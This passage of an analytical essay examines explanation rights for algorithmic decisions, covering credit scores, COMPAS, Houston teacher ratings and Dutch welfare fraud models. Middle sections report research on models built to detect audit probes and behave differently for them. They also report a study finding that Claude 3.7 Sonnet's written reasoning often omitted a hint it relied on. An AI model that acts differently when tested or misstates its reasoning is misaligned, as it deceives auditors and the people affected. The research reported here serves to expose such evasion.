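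That September the data protection authority went further in a case against KSV1870, another credit agency. According to noyb, the Austrian privacy group behind the complaint, KSV1870 must explain the score in understandable terms. Datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority also barred KSV1870 from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent.

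Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since made the right harder to use. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided in June, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score because scores like this were decisive for the agency's clients. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the score led to a particular decision about this man, and the possibility that it had was not enough.

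The requirement follows the wording of the GDPR, which ties the explanation to an automated decision. But a customer may need the explanation to find out whether there was such a decision. If a shop offers a man only payment in advance, he may not know that it checked his credit, let alone how much the score counted.

German courts now seem to require less proof that a score decided the outcome. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on SCHUFA, the credit agency in the earlier European case. If a company refuses a customer soon after receiving the score, the timing can be sufficient evidence that the score was decisive. SCHUFA had given the customer in this case a table of percentages without explaining why his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank. Still, in *SCHUFA-Urteil*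 (Nicolas, 2026), the tech site ifun.de headlined the ruling as a victory for the data collectors, since customers can demand details only if a company relied decisively on the score.

### An explanation from a phone company

Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung* (2026), a notice the mobile operator issued in January, gives an idea of what Austrian customers now receive. It describes scores that Magenta buys from the credit agency CRIF. One depends only on payment problems such as unpaid debts and insolvency. Another also uses age, sex, name and address, and for private contracts runs from 250 to 700. Neither uses income or wealth. Magenta feeds the scores and the same personal details into a machine-learning model that estimates how likely the customer is to default.

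The notice is clear and in some ways frank. It warns that moving house can change a customer's score, and that the score can also change when CRIF's overall statistics do, even if nothing about the customer has changed. It also offers a human review. But it does not give the cut-off scores or say how much an address counts, and it describes the exact calculation as CRIF's trade secret. A refused customer would still not know whether her age, her street or an old debt had been decisive. If Magenta sent her only this notice, it would probably not meet the data protection authority's expectations.

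Like the Uber drivers, customers have learned more by combining their records. More than 2,400 people requested their data from CRIF and shared it with noyb, which compared over 28,000 scores. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports that men scored significantly worse than women, and city dwellers lower than rural residents. The participants volunteered, so they may not be typical.

Knowing about such a pattern does not make it unlawful. According to heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026), Austria's Supreme Court allows agencies to score people without any real information about how they pay their bills, and objected only to the trade in addresses. noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof* emphasizes the court's objection to CRIF's collection of data from address publishers and says it clears the way for a class action. According to News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen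 Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026), noyb sued CRIF in June 2026 and announced that the class action would follow later that year.

### What would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This is a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. Producing such an explanation requires only the ability to enter data into the system and see the results, but the customer usually lacks even that, so she depends on the company.

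Their method looks for the smallest change to an application that would produce the desired result. In symbols, it solves

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real application, *x*′ is an altered one, *f*(*x*′) is its score, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises an altered application for missing that score, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. A computer raises *λ* until the altered application comes close enough to the required score, while keeping *d* as small as it can.

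The applicant with a score of −1.7 needs another 1.7 points, and the company can truthfully give her either of two explanations. If only her income changed, she would need 1.7 ÷ 0.04 = 42.5 thousand more, or €72,500 in all. If she had not missed a payment, her score would have been −0.5, and an income of €42,500 would have been enough.

It has reasons to prefer giving her the €72,500 figure, which sounds final and may lead her to give up. That figure also doesn't reveal the missed payment. If the missed payment is a mistake in her file, it is the one item she could have corrected. The correction would have brought her score to −0.5, which is still a refusal but much closer to approval. If the payment really was late, she cannot undo it, though it may eventually drop out of her file.

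A company asked for the smallest change still has to choose how to compare a year with a thousand euros. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much people typically differ on that factor and adding up the results. The table shows the distances if the typical difference is €10,000 for income, 2 years for time at an address, and either 1 or 0.25 for missed payments.

| Change that would bring approval | Distance if missed payments typically differ by 1 | Distance if they typically differ by 0.25 |
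|---|---|---|
| Income of €72,500 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| No missed payment and income of €42,500 | 1 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 |
| 20 years at the same address | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the first case, the method's explanation includes the missed payment, and in the second it includes only her income. The recommended measure, the median distance from the median, is zero if more than half of applicants have never missed a payment. The company then can't divide by it and has to choose another figure.

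Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here. It would help less with the CRIF score, which uses age, sex and address. A man may learn that he would have passed if he were a woman or lived in the countryside. He can do little with this to improve his score, but he might use it to argue that the score is discriminatory.

### LIME and Shapley values

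Other methods estimate how much each factor contributed to a result. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs altered versions of an application through the system and fits a simple formula to the results. It gives more weight to versions close to the original, so the formula shows which factors mattered for applications similar to that one.

The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. If LIME is given only approvals and refusals, and makes only tiny changes to the data of the applicant who scored −1.7, every version is refused and no factor seems to matter. With larger changes, some versions are approved and the factors appear in the explanation.

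Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to share the gains from cooperation fairly. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into SHAP, a method for explaining predictions. SHAP starts with an average applicant and replaces the average facts with the real applicant's, one at a time, measuring how much the score changes at each step. Because the change can depend on the order of the replacements, a fact's contribution is its average change over all possible orders.

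With a simple scorecard the order makes no difference, and each contribution is the weight multiplied by the distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000, has lived at one address for 8 years, and has missed 0.25 payments. That gives an average score of 0.5, and the refused applicant's contributions are:

Income: 0.04 × (30 − 50) = −0.8

Address: 0.1 × (3 − 8) = −0.5

Missed payments: −1.2 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.9

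They add up to −2.2, the full change from 0.5 to −1.7. The missed payment appears to be the main reason for the refusal. But the company might instead compare her with approved customers, who earn €60,000 on average and otherwise look the same. Income then contributes −1.2 and becomes the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed.

Shapley values also differ from counterfactuals, which show what changes would have led to a different decision. In the first comparison, the missed payment contributes most, but removing it would not have got her approved, whereas a higher income alone would have.

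### How companies could manipulate an explanation

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often gave different answers about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between these answers. A company that wants to hide something can therefore try several methods and report the most convenient answer.

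It can also build a system to deceive the methods. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods submit artificial applications, many of which look odd, such as one from a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years. The researchers built a program that decided real applications by race but detected the artificial ones and decided those by a harmless factor. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless factor, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

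Slack, Hilgard and two of the same colleagues did something similar with counterfactuals in 2021, training models that seemed to require equally large changes from different groups. But when a favoured group's applications were altered slightly, the search found a much easier way for them to get approved. The system would look fair to an auditor who did not know about the alteration.

More recent work suggests that a company may not even need to tamper with its model to hide discrimination. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hyunseung Hwang, Andrew Bell and colleagues found that ordinary choices in preparing data, such as how to divide ages into bands, could change how important a factor looked. Choices made to hide discrimination would be hard to distinguish from routine work. The Austrian expert had asked the agency to disclose its bands, which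 would at least have made such choices visible.

A system's own written explanation is no more reliable. In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, language models answered test questions that contained hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. A lender that let such a model decide on loans could mislead applicants by passing on the model's stated reasons, even in good faith.

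These results strengthen the case for the expert's list. Slack and Hilgard's program could give misleading results because it recognised the artificial applications. The expert wanted to test the formula on scores that the agency had already sold about real people, which it could not change afterwards without falsifying its records. A regulator could also make companies choose their explanation method, comparison group and measure of distance in advance, so that they could not pick a convenient explanation for each customer.

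These checks require more access than an explanation does. The company can usually query its own system to find out which factors counted, but an outsider who suspects the company of lying may need its records, its formula and perhaps the system itself.

### Why companies should explain their decisions

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. Institutions such as employers, schools and courts have power over people and are hard to leave. People need to be able to represent their interests to the decision-makers and pursue those interests within the rules. To do that, they need to know the rules beforehand, so that they can plan, and to know afterwards how the rules were applied, so that they can object to mistakes.

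In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that when people can't understand a system, they can't see how they could affect its results, which makes it harder for them to plan and shape their own lives. This would be a problem even if the system were accurate, fair and open to appeal. For example, a job applicant who knows she was rejected for poor references can look for better ones before she applies again, instead of guessing what to change.

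On Vaassen's account, a factor explains a result if changing it, with everything else held fixed, tends to change the result. People can know this without knowing the mechanism, just as they can use a volume control without understanding the electronics. Counterfactual explanations fit this account well. The account also implies that people should be able to learn what will count before they apply, whereas CK had to ask after she was refused.

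Vaassen is mainly concerned with life-changing decisions, and the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract is unlikely to be one. But an agency can sell scores about the same person to many companies. noyb found that a bank, an energy supplier and a phone company all checked customers with CRIF. A poor score may therefore also count against someone who applies for a loan or an electricity contract, which makes the case for explaining it stronger than if it affected only one phone contract.

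### Is this a double standard?

In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues object that critics demand more of algorithms than of people. Nobody understands what happens in a judge's brain, and a hiring committee that says "Candidate B lacks the relevant experience" has given an acceptable reason. Zerilli and his colleagues think algorithms should have to provide the same kind of reason, and no more. The same year, Alex London similarly pointed out that doctors often use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

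The reasons people give for their decisions may also be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. A bank manager who sincerely says that an applicant's business plan was weak may likewise have been put off by her accent.

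Vaassen replies that his argument applies equally to people and machines. A committee that refuses to say what it looks for hides the same opportunities from applicants as an opaque program does. He asks for the factors that made a difference, at a level people can use, which is roughly what a good rejection letter contains. By this standard, the CJEU asked no more of the agency than applicants can reasonably ask of a human lender.

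The reply works less well for the expert's list, since hardly any bank manager has to produce a formula and 100 earlier decisions. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have argued that a higher standard for algorithms can be justified, and the credit agency seems a good candidate. It can apply the same mistake to everyone it scores, while a prejudiced manager affects only one branch. Its decisions are also much easier to check. If the agency has kept the old version of its program, it can rerun the decision without the missed payment in seconds, whereas nobody can put a manager back in the same state of mind to decide again.

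## Checking and challenging a secret score in a Wisconsin court and in Houston schools

People usually can't rerun a decision that a credit agency has made about them, though the agency can do it in seconds. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, and a group of teachers in Houston asked courts for a way to check scores that private companies had calculated by secret methods. Both relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Loomis lost in 2016. A year later the teachers won a ruling, and then a settlement that protected their jobs.

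### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the trial judge ordered a background report before sentencing him. The report came with a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe.

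COMPAS draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016) describes a test of 137 questions, which cover drug use, employment, social life and beliefs as well as past crimes. The program compares the person with a national sample and gives three scores from one to ten, for the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three, and the judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

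Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He pointed to a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied on a report that the defence had not seen in full. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by the behaviour of other people and took his sex into account. Nobody in court could say exactly how the program used sex. Loomis thought being a man raised his score, while the state thought the program only compared men with other men.

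The court replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, including 12 arrests, and he could have corrected any mistake or argued that other facts made the scores wrong. This is a fair answer to a complaint about secret evidence, but Loomis also wanted to know how the program had weighed the answers, which he could not learn from the list.

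### Permission with warnings

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Any report that includes the scores must now carry written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Two further warnings are that nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

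The warnings are accurate, but they are hard to act on. A judge who reads them still doesn't know whether to treat a score of eight as a six or to ignore it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers warned about discrimination followed the biased model anyway. The requirement for independent reasons is also a problem. The score adds nothing if the other reasons are enough to justify the sentence, but if they are evenly balanced, even a small influence from the score may decide the sentence, which is what the court wanted to prevent.

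In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's statement and let the sentence stand, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The decision was unanimous, but Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused the offer without giving a reason.

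### The Houston teachers

The teachers' scores came from EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. It estimates how much a teacher adds to pupils' test results by comparing those results with predictions based on the pupils' earlier results.

Suppose a teacher has 25 pupils who score, on average, 3 points below the prediction. The model divides this by a measure of uncertainty, say 1.2, which gives −2.5. If the district puts everyone below −2 in its lowest category, she is in trouble. But suppose that five of the pupils joined her class just before the test and scored 9 points below the prediction on average. Without them, the calculation is:

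(25 × −3 − 5 × −9) ÷ 20 = −1.5

−1.5 ÷ 1.2 = −1.25

I have kept the uncertainty at 1.2 for simplicity. Changing the class list was enough to move the teacher out of the lowest category. She can check the list but not the predictions, because the model calculates them from the results of many other pupils and teachers. SAS did not disclose its method to the teachers or even to the school district.

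The district wanted to remove most of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. In 2014 their union and several teachers sued. Their expert got limited access to SAS's code under confidentiality rules but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes happened and that it would not promptly correct them. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

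In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' claim about fair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their other claims, including that it was irrational to use the scores at all. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public body bases important job decisions on a secret method that is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone.

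The teachers had asked for a way to check their scores, but the case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district instead agreed not to use EVAAS scores to dismiss teachers for as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards their legal costs. It had let its contract with SAS lapse the year before.

### Why the results differed

Both courts accepted that people have a right to accurate information. The Wisconsin court applied this to the answers that went into COMPAS and the scores that came out, while the Houston court also included the calculation of the score. Smith relied on a 1970 appeal ruling that a teacher facing dismissal must get the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. Loomis's 21 answers would probably have failed that test. The requirements for sentencing are less strict, and in Wisconsin the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply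 to it.

Loomis's judge had other grounds for the sentence, while in Houston a low score could itself be the reason a teacher lost their job. The teachers also had better evidence. Their expert had tried and failed to reproduce the scores, and the district had admitted leaving known mistakes uncorrected. Loomis's expert could only say that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even which state those people came from.

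The contrast is limited because Smith decided only that the teachers had a case worth trying. The district might have won at trial, whereas the Loomis ruling is final and binds every trial court in Wisconsin.

### When is a decision wrong?

Neither court had to say what evidence would prove a score wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to answer that question for automated decisions in general in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision: a refused borrower who seeks recourse wants to become someone who will repay, while one who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid the loan.

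They then define two ways a decision about her can be wrong. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay and 0 if not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of people with her characteristics *x* who repay, and let *τ* be the bank's cut-off. The bank doesn't know *p*, so it lends if a model's estimate of *p* is above *τ*.

- The decision is normatively contestable if it doesn't match *y*, for example because the bank refused someone who would have repaid.
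- It is epistemically contestable if it doesn't match what *p*(*x*) and *τ* call for. If the cut-off is 80% and 90% of people like her repay, the bank should lend to her. If the model's estimate is only 70%, the refusal is wrong on the bank's own terms.

Two weaker levels concern other people, real or imaginary, whose characteristics are close to hers. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would produce the wrong decision for such a person. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate for such a person is wrong, even if the decision would be right.

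The scheme takes the bank's aims and cut-off as given. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. But it does not help anyone who objects to the principles behind a score, such as a defendant who thinks courts should punish people only for what they have done.

### Why common explanations are not enough

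Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular kinds of explanation reach only the two weaker levels, even when people combine them with correct intuitions about how decisions should work. The table adapts their example. The bank should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but the model's estimates rise too fast and then fall when they should keep rising.

| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
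|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Refuse | Lend |
| 49% | 98% | Refuse | Lend |
| 55% | 90% | Lend | Lend |
| 60% | 80% | Lend | Lend |
| 74% | 52% | Lend | Lend |
| 80% | 40% | Lend | Refuse |

With a counterfactual explanation, the applicant at 20% learns that the bank would have lent to someone at 26%, and the applicant at 80% learns that it would have lent to someone at 74%. If people this similar should get the same decision, the model has made a mistake in each case. For the first applicant, the refusal was right and the mistake is the loan at 26%. For the second, the refusal is the mistake. The explanations don't show which applicant the bank has wronged.

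LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person. At 60%, it would show that a better chance of repaying lowers the estimate. This is absurd and proves that the estimates nearby are wrong. Yet the bank rightly lends to everyone between 51% and 69%.

Anchors, a method from the researchers who created LIME, looks for a rule under which the decision almost never changes. Here it might report that the bank lends to anyone between 26% and 74%. Someone who knows that a chance below 50% is a good reason to refuse can see that this rule gives the wrong result at 49%, though it gives the right one for the applicant at 55%.

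The problem also occurs with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of 1,000 German loan records and found a refused applicant whom it would have approved if she had asked for 1,382 instead of 1,344. It would be very odd for a slightly larger loan to be safer, but the model's mistake may have been approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The model was deliberately crude. It was correct for 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

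Their proof is sound, but an applicant can still use an explanation to challenge the bank. If the bank stands by its loan at 74%, it will struggle to defend its refusal at 80%. She can make the bank choose between the two decisions, although she can't prove which is right.

### Evidence about the person

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own decision and can justify reversing it.

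One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about her. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in such choices and perform about equally well. For one applicant, 65 would refuse and 35 would lend. If lending is correct, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, 35 are. Whatever the truth, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong:

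*θ* = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

This is a strong reason to review her case, but I think it's a weak reason to reverse the decision without a review, since refusal may still be correct. A bank could also hide the disagreement by comparing nearly identical models, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to choose models at random from all the plausible ones. And if every model learned from the same faulty records, they may all agree on the wrong answer.

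Loomis might have used this kind of evidence without seeing Northpointe's formula. Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that model had rated him medium risk, he could have asked why the judge should believe COMPAS instead. But with 12 arrests, both might well have rated him high risk. The study also suggests that courts would lose little accuracy by using a simple tool that anyone can check.

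The most familiar evidence against a score is wrong data. Suppose a risk tool adds 2 points for each arrest and labels anyone with 20 points or more as high risk. A man has 24 points because his file shows 12 arrests, but three of them belong to someone with the same name. With the correct nine, he would have 18 points and would not be labeled high risk. To show this, he needs to see his file and find out what score the tool would give with the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to try alternative inputs.

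In 2017, the law scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. A parole board refused to release him after COMPAS gave him a high score. He found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate the score, but he could not show how much it had mattered because the weights were secret.

The remaining kind is neglected overruling evidence, a fact left out of the model that would change the result. Suppose 70 of every 100 people with a man's record reoffend, and a tool labels all of them high risk because 70% is above its cut-off of 50%. Ten of the 100 have completed a treatment programme, and only two of those ten reoffend. If the man is one of the ten, his risk is 20%, so the label is wrong for him even though it is right for the group as a whole. Labelling those ten low risk also reduces the total number of errors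 from 30 to 24, with 2 among the ten and 22 among the other 90.

Perhaps nobody has counted how many people reoffend after the programme, so the man has to persuade someone that the programme matters. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the state's corrections department expects staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account.

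The table shows what each kind of evidence would have required in the two disputes.

| Evidence | For Loomis | For a Houston teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | His record, and other risk tools of similar accuracy | The district's test results, and other models of similar accuracy |
| Wrong data | The 21 answers, which he had, and a new score with any mistake corrected | Her class list and a new analysis of the whole district |
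| Neglected overruling facts | A judge willing to hear them | A manager with the authority to set the score aside |

None of these requires the formula. The formula would help with wrong data if the company refused to rerun the program, but in Houston even an expert with some access to the code could not reproduce the scores.

### How much evidence should be enough?

Explanations look more useful if they only have to get a decision reviewed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets this lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision, and this difference accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. By Huang and Grote's standard, the loan applicants at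 80% and 20% could both get a review, but the review for the applicant at 20% should fail.

The papers also concentrate on different grounds for contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that discrimination can be one, but they leave it aside because fairness researchers already discuss it widely. Huang and Grote put it first. If a rejected applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, he has a good basis for a complaint, even if a small change to his work experience would also have got him one. This is true whether or not the model predicted his performance correctly.

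Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A company that has to provide one explanation can choose a harmless one, and an applicant may not know what to ask for. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. He could have learned that a higher test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to connect the test with his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work.

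The number of possible questions also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but invite her to an interview if she were a white man. With four characteristics that each have two values, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of changes to try, and with six there are 63.

For finding wrong data, Huang and Grote recommend the simpler step of showing a person her file and asking whether it is correct. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, this would reveal the mistake at once, while it may take many counterfactuals before one happens to reveal it.

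Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let people ask a limited number of their own questions, with help from case workers who know the system, the law and earlier complaints. A case worker could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. This process would cost much more than an automatic explanation, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

### What 168 cases suggest

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveys 168 disputes over algorithms in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 to see whether access to evidence about the system helps people win. Among the 120 resolved disputes, people with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%). People without access succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%), a case in which California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

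Good explanations did not make up for a lack of access. People lost all four cases in which they had received a detailed explanation but had no access. Among those with access, the success rate was about the same however good the explanation had been. Even with access, people lost six cases against online platforms, although the courts examined the algorithms closely. Stewart attributes these losses mainly to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

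These figures are weak evidence of how much access would help the next person. Stewart acknowledges that they almost certainly reflect selection. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who get access and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, which would have done better anyway. Government agencies had access in all of their resolved cases, but they also have investigators, money and legal powers that a defendant like Loomis lacks. Also, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved.

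The coding adds to the uncertainty. One person classified every case, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and put 47 in the same access category. That person was consistent, but a second person might have made different choices. Under Stewart's rules, a case could count as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with specific claims are more likely to win, so this rule itself creates part of the link between access and winning.

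Some classifications are also doubtful. Loomis counts as having had no access, although he saw his scores and the answers behind them. CK, the Austrian phone customer, counts as having had full access and won, although she may never have got her explanation. A few entries, such as Amazon's internal review of a hiring tool, are not legal disputes. The published list contains 14 resolved cases without access, while Stewart's discussion counts 11, apparently because it treats three lost cases as having had access. If those three are counted as having had no access, the success rate without access is 1 in 14.

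The gap is too large for a few such changes to close. The survey supports the modest conclusion that people who get nothing from inside or outside the system rarely win in court. The Houston case fits this pattern, though the survey does not include it.

### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes a right to test a system with altered inputs. Anyone rejected with the help of an algorithm would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The company would have to run them on the version of the model used in the decision. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would start from a presumption in the applicant's favour.

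Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 in an automated hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference, but it would not automatically get her the job.

Under Freiesleben and colleagues' standard, Maria has shown only that the model is wrong about her or about an imaginary younger engineer, if the two deserve the same score. Huang and Grote's standard would count her result as good evidence of age discrimination, and she should get a review. Stewart's proposal works best for complaints like hers, that a factor should not have counted at all.

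One query that changed "male" to "female" would also have helped Loomis by showing how much his sex affected his scores, which neither side's lawyers could tell the court. It would not have shown whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or used his sex to choose the group it compared him with, but he objected to both.

One worry is that people will learn to cheat. Stewart argues that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system. Stewart also argues that paired tests for housing discrimination, in which testers submit applications that differ in only one characteristic, have worked in the US since 1968 without much gaming. The first argument fails for simple systems. If a program adds up three weighted facts and reports the exact score, four queries are enough to work out the whole formula. A 100-item questionnaire scored the same way would take 101 queries,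 and three people with 50 queries each could pool that many.

How much harm this does depends on which facts the score uses. A defendant who learns how much an arrest counts can't delete one from his record, but he might change his interview answers about his friends or beliefs. The danger is greater in fraud detection, since criminals could learn how to avoid suspicion, and Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

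The formula is therefore harder to keep secret than Stewart suggests. A company could report only a broad band, such as low, medium or high, which would reveal less about the formula but also hide smaller effects. Or a regulator could run the tests and tell the person only what is relevant to the complaint, much as the European court wanted judges to do with trade secrets.

Companies could cheat too, by making a system behave well when it detects a test. Researchers have already built programs that deceive explanation methods this way. Stewart proposes surprise inspections with unusual inputs, records of how the system handles test queries, and penalties for treating those queries differently from real applications.

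The cost is uncertain. Stewart compares the proposal with disputes over American credit reports, which number about 8 million a year and cost $5 to $10 each, or $40 million to $80 million in total. But correcting a credit report doesn't require a company to keep old models running or to defend its weights in an appeal. Professional help would add to the cost, but without it the right would mostly benefit people who already know what to test. Stewart suggests publicly funded services for difficult cases and standard sets of tests that run on request.

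For some systems, such questions are expensive to answer. A Houston teacher who wanted to know what her score would have been without the five late arrivals would have needed a new analysis of the whole district, and each teacher with a similar question would have needed another. The district could have paid for these analyses, had independent experts check the data and code before anyone saw a score, or taken the cheapest option and stopped dismissing people because of the scores.

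## Inspecting the welfare fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers wanted to check their own scores. Dutch campaigners went to court over a whole system for detecting welfare fraud, and in 2020 they won because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. Rotterdam and Amsterdam later let journalists examine their fraud models in great detail. Amsterdam also showed its plans to a council of welfare recipients, who asked the city not to use such a model at all.

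### A risk model nobody could check

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a legal scheme that let Dutch public bodies link their records about people and search them for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The state explained the method only in outline to The Hague District Court (2020). A person scored points for each risk indicator, such as a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, and rarer indicators earned more points. If the total passed a cut-off and an analyst agreed the case deserved investigation, the government could issue a "risk report". The report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

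Human rights and privacy groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state replied that its inspectors had validated the model, but the indicators and the data used in each project were secret, so the judges couldn't assess the validation. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. They couldn't check whether the safeguards removed that risk, and they ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

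The groups therefore won without proving that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, which would have been very hard without seeing the model. Anyone could check a Robodebt debt with a calculator, but SyRI's critics didn't have the information they needed to check its results. The court treated this lack of information as a defect in the law itself. It also objected that the law allowed the use of almost every kind of personal data and required no independent review before a project began.

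The judges did not object to risk profiles as such, and they accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. They also refused to order the state to disclose its models, partly because a separate legal procedure existed for that. As in Houston, the method stayed secret even though the authorities could no longer rely on it.

### What the files from Rotterdam revealed

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. Some had to send in bank statements, and others got home visits from investigators who reportedly counted the toothbrushes. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to bias, according to a WIRED story republished by the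 Pulitzer Center.

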